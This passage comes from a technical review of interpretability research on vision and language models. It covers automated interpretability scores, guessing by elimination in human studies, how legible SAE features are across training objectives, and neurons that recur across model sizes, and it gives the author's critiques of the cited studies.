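A unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such choices. For example, suppose q₁ has an average similarity of 0.5 to the most activating examples and 0.3 to the least activating ones, while q₂ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then d(q₁) is 0.2, d(q₂) is −0.1, and p is sigmoid(0.3/0.16) ≈ 0.87.

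The formula printed in the paper multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing by it. This is presumably a mistake, because multiplying would limit scores to about 0.65 for similarities between −1 and 1, and the paper reports scores as high as 0.99.

Across the units from the 2023 study, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that the noise in the human data allows. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to pick the units they expected to be easiest and hardest in two networks, then tested them in a new experiment with 236 people. The units with high scores were easier than randomly chosen ones, and the units with low scores were harder.

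They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 image models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. The best units scored around 0.95 in every model, so most of the difference between models came from their worst units. In the models with the widest spread, the scores formed two groups. One group was similar to the scores of units in other models, and the other was only slightly above 0.5, where people would do little better than guessing.

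A small group of units that are very hard to understand can account for most of the range in average scores between models. If 10% of a model's units scored 0.55 and the rest scored 0.92, the average would be 0.88. If 30% scored 0.55, the average would be 0.81, even though the typical unit would be just as easy to understand. The score doesn't distinguish hard units that are polysemantic from those that detect a single visual pattern that neither people nor DreamSim can recognise.

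Wider layers had higher scores, which is expected if extra width lets features separate. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between relative width and score was 0.94. But the researchers calculated it from the averages of only five groups of layers, which hides most of the variation, and they note that width may be correlated with other factors, such as depth. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, and the correlation between accuracy and score was between −0.5 and −0.6.

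### How the score changes during training

Zimmermann and colleagues also used the automatic score to follow every unit in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 100 passes through the data. The units' average score was above chance before training, apparently because many random units responded to colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, mostly because of the later layers, and then declined for the rest of training while accuracy improved.

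The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as one for blue, because blue in an image makes a fish slightly more likely. People find these easy to understand, but the network later replaces them with more complex detectors. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that detectors for objects and scenes appeared later than those for patterns and textures.

If this explanation is right, the score could fall without any unit becoming polysemantic. A detector for a dog's ear seen from behind has one meaning but is harder to recognise than a detector for blue. The decline, which was seen in only one network, therefore doesn't contradict Jermyn and colleagues' finding that the number of monosemantic neurons in their small networks kept rising late in training.

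### How people can choose correctly by elimination

In their 2026 paper *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues showed that a person can sometimes answer the forced choice between two pictures correctly without knowing what a unit detects. If the least activating examples all show corn and one of the two new pictures does too, the other must be the right answer.

To measure how much this matters, they replaced the most activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal little about what the unit detects. With these pictures, people should have done no better than guessing, which is right 50% of the time. People were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, both significantly above chance.

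The difference in baselines undermines the comparison between the two models. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's baseline puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with about 27 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

Another reasonable correction accounts for ResNet-50's higher baseline, which leaves it less room to improve. If people either know what a unit detects or fall back on elimination, we should divide each gain by the distance from the baseline to 100%. That gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and about 27/46 for ViT-B/32, or roughly 58% for each. The safest conclusion is that the original three-point difference is not evidence that ResNet-50's units are easier to understand.

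The automatic score probably has the same flaw, because it also rises when the wrong picture resembles the least activating examples. The two measured baselines differ by 6.4 points, more than half of the 11-point range across all 835 models. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other models, so their ranking could change considerably.

### Six image models with different training objectives

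Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no wrong picture to eliminate, and used them to compare six vision transformers. Two had learned from labeled pictures. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections of pictures for many different uses. Of these, CLIP and SigLIP learn from pictures with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from pictures alone.

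The researchers trained an SAE on the final output of each model. They took one picture from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and chose the three SAE features that contributed most to each picture's classification. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture and nine photographs that strongly activated it, with heatmaps showing where it was active. In one task they clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the feature to be active, and in the other they described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

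The score for clicks, called localizability, depends on how hot the heatmap of the new picture is at the chosen point. Let p be the fraction of the picture that is cooler than that point, and m the fraction that is cooler than the picture's average heat. The score is

p / (2m) if p is below m, and

½ + (p − m) / (2(1 − m)) otherwise.

A click on a point of average heat scores 0.5, and a click on the hottest point scores 1. If m is 0.7 and p is 0.91, the score is 0.85.

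The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, but a random click would average only 0.4 in this example, and even less for a feature confined to a small area, where m is higher. This puts models with concentrated features at a slight disadvantage, so it can't explain why they did better in the study.

The table gives each model's median score, multiplied by 100. It also shows the results of scoring the same clicks against heatmaps made by a second method, and how closely different people's descriptions of a feature agreed.

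| Model | Learned from | Localizability | Localizability, second heatmap method | Agreement between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 |

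People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of the four foundation models, which are about the same size. But with the second heatmap method, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller ViT-S scores below both CLIP and DINOv3. The descriptions are better evidence that training on labels helps, because they don't depend on where people clicked, and people agreed more about the features of both models trained on labels.

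The training objective alone can't explain the ranking. CLIP and SigLIP both learn from captions but are 8.3 points apart, and DINOv3 is 8.6 points ahead of DINOv2. Both gaps are larger than the one between ViT-B and CLIP. The choice of pictures may also favour the models trained on labels. If those models learned ImageNet's categories, the features that matter most for classifying ImageNet pictures are likely to match things people can name.

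More importantly, these results describe SAE features, not neurons. An SAE is meant to separate features that share neurons, so a model with highly polysemantic neurons could still score high. The study therefore measures how easy a model's features are to interpret after an SAE separates them, and doesn't show which training objective makes neurons more polysemantic.

Colin and colleagues also conclude that legibility is unrelated to a model's ability, because none of its correlations with performance on three visual tasks were significant. But with only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The correlations with localizability were −0.48 for classification and −0.54 for dividing a picture into objects. These are close to the correlation Zimmermann and colleagues found across 835 models, so six models are too few to rule out a trade-off.

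The best predictor of legibility was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the picture. This concentration correlated at 0.91 with localizability and at 0.99 with how well people's descriptions matched the feature. DINOv3's objective encourages local features, which may be why it did better than DINOv2. But the 2023 study found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activity was and how well people understood it. The two studies examined different kinds of units, and properties that distinguish one model from another don't necessarily distinguish units within a model.

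### Neurons that recur in different models

The effect of size is easier to isolate within a family of language models such as Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same mixture of text and the same number of tokens. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used several families to study what they call Rosetta neurons, which behave alike in independently trained models. These are MLP neurons recorded after the activation function, unlike the units in most of the other comparisons.

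To find them, the researchers take two models of about the same size and follow three steps:

1. Run the same 10 million or so tokens of text through both models. If the models divide the text into tokens differently, use only the boundaries they share and average each neuron's outputs between them.
2. Calculate the correlation between the outputs of every neuron in one model and every neuron in the other.
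3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's closest match.

For image models, they match a model that generates pictures with one that recognises them, using 50,000 generated pictures.

The language models had about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. The number of recurring neurons grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many recurring ones, so the recurring share of its neurons is about 40% of the smaller model's. Image models with up to 5 billion parameters had exponents in the same range.

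The curves fit the data very closely, but each is based on only three to six pairs or groups of models. The pattern doesn't seem to come from the matching method, since untrained networks had few matches and no clear trend with size. Shuffling one model's outputs so that they no longer lined up with the text left only about 20 to 100 matches.

### Whether recurring neurons have one meaning

Dravid and colleagues found that recurring neurons become more selective as models grow, while other neurons do not. In language models, they compared each neuron's output weights with the direction of every token the model can produce. They calculated the excess kurtosis of these similarities, which is high when a neuron strongly favours or suppresses a few tokens and has little effect on the others. In Pythia, average excess kurtosis rose with model size for recurring neurons, but fell and stayed close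 to zero for the rest.

This measure reflects a neuron's effect on the model's output rather than the inputs that activate it. A neuron that promotes five words about cooking and five about law would score as high as one that promotes ten words about cooking. A monosemantic neuron could also score low if it mainly sends its signal to later neurons.

For image models, GPT-5.4 judged whether a single visual feature explained all 20 pictures that most activated each neuron. In CLIP-style models, the share it judged monosemantic rose with model size among recurring neurons and fell among other neurons. Smaller tests on DINOv2 and on image generators showed the same pattern.

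In a check on the method, GPT-5.4 was 79% accurate at predicting which of ten new pictures would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was shown more pictures, it labeled fewer neurons monosemantic, but the gap between recurring neurons and the rest stayed about the same. The percentages of neurons labeled monosemantic are therefore more useful for comparing the two groups than for counting polysemantic neurons.

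A recurring neuron can be very selective. One in Pythia-6.9B seemed to respond to the programming language JavaScript, so the researchers used it to search a collection of code in several languages and kept the functions that activated it most. These matched the JavaScript functions almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. (F1 is high only if a search finds most of the right items and few wrong ones.) A non-recurring neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection, and often selected code in PHP, another language for websites.

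The search had to pick out about 58,000 JavaScript functions from a much larger collection, so it is much better evidence than a list of 20 top-activating examples. But it included only code, so it can't show whether the neuron also responds to something unrelated in ordinary text. The researchers also picked this neuron as an illustration, so it may not be typical.

Even if recurring neurons are more often monosemantic in a larger model, the average neuron in that model may be more polysemantic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recurring neurons make up 20% of the neurons in a small model and 10% in a large one. If the monosemantic share rises from 60% to 80% among recurring neurons but falls from 30% to 25% among the others, the overall share falls from 36% to about 31%.

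### A capacity model of both trends

To explain why recurring neurons become both more selective and a smaller share of the total, Dravid and colleagues use a model in which features compete for a limited budget, much as in the theory of Scherlis and colleagues. They rank features by importance and assume that the feature at rank r has importance proportional to 1/rᵝ, with β above 1. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, which is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. If sᵣ is 3, the feature accounts for 75% of the neuron's variance.

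The network maximises

Σ wᵣ ln(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where wᵣ is the importance of feature r, N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a badly mixed feature helps more than making an already clean one cleaner. Raising s from 0 to 1 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while raising it from 10 to 11 adds only 0.09.

The best solution is

sᵣ = (r₀/r)ᵝ − 1

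for features ranked above a cutoff r₀, and zero for the rest. The rest share neurons with other features. Dravid and colleagues assume that a neuron recurs in another model only if one feature dominates it, because each model mixes the less important features in its own way.

The table shows an example with β = 2, where a feature needs an isolation score of at least 3 for its neuron to recur.

| Budget (κN) | Cutoff (r₀) | Recurring neurons | Isolation score of the 10th feature |
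|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 50 | 101 |
| 40,000 | 201 | 100 | 403 |

A network with four times as many neurons has twice as many recurring neurons, and the tenth feature is about four times as well isolated. More generally, the number of recurring neurons is proportional to N^(1/β), where N is the total number of neurons, so exponents between 0.5 and 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

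The model reproduces both trends, but it doesn't predict the exponent, because nobody has measured β independently for these networks. It also assumes that a network of any size represents more features than it has neurons. If the number of features stopped growing, a large enough network could isolate them all, and the mixed remainder would shrink.

The assumption that polysemantic neurons don't recur may also be too strong. In the toy models trained on word frequencies, how features overlapped depended on which ones occurred together in the data. Two language models trained on similar text might therefore mix the same features in a neuron, and the matching method would count that neuron as recurring.

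DINOv3 is an exception to the scaling pattern, because its number of recurring neurons doesn't rise steadily with size as DINOv2's does. Dravid and colleagues suspect the cause is an extra training constraint that keeps some statistics of DINOv3's internal activity close to their values from earlier in training. This suggests that the objective can affect individual neurons as well as SAE features, but the two models also differ in other ways, such as how finely they divide an image. A stronger test would be to train several sizes of the same model with and without the constraint and count the recurring neurons in each.
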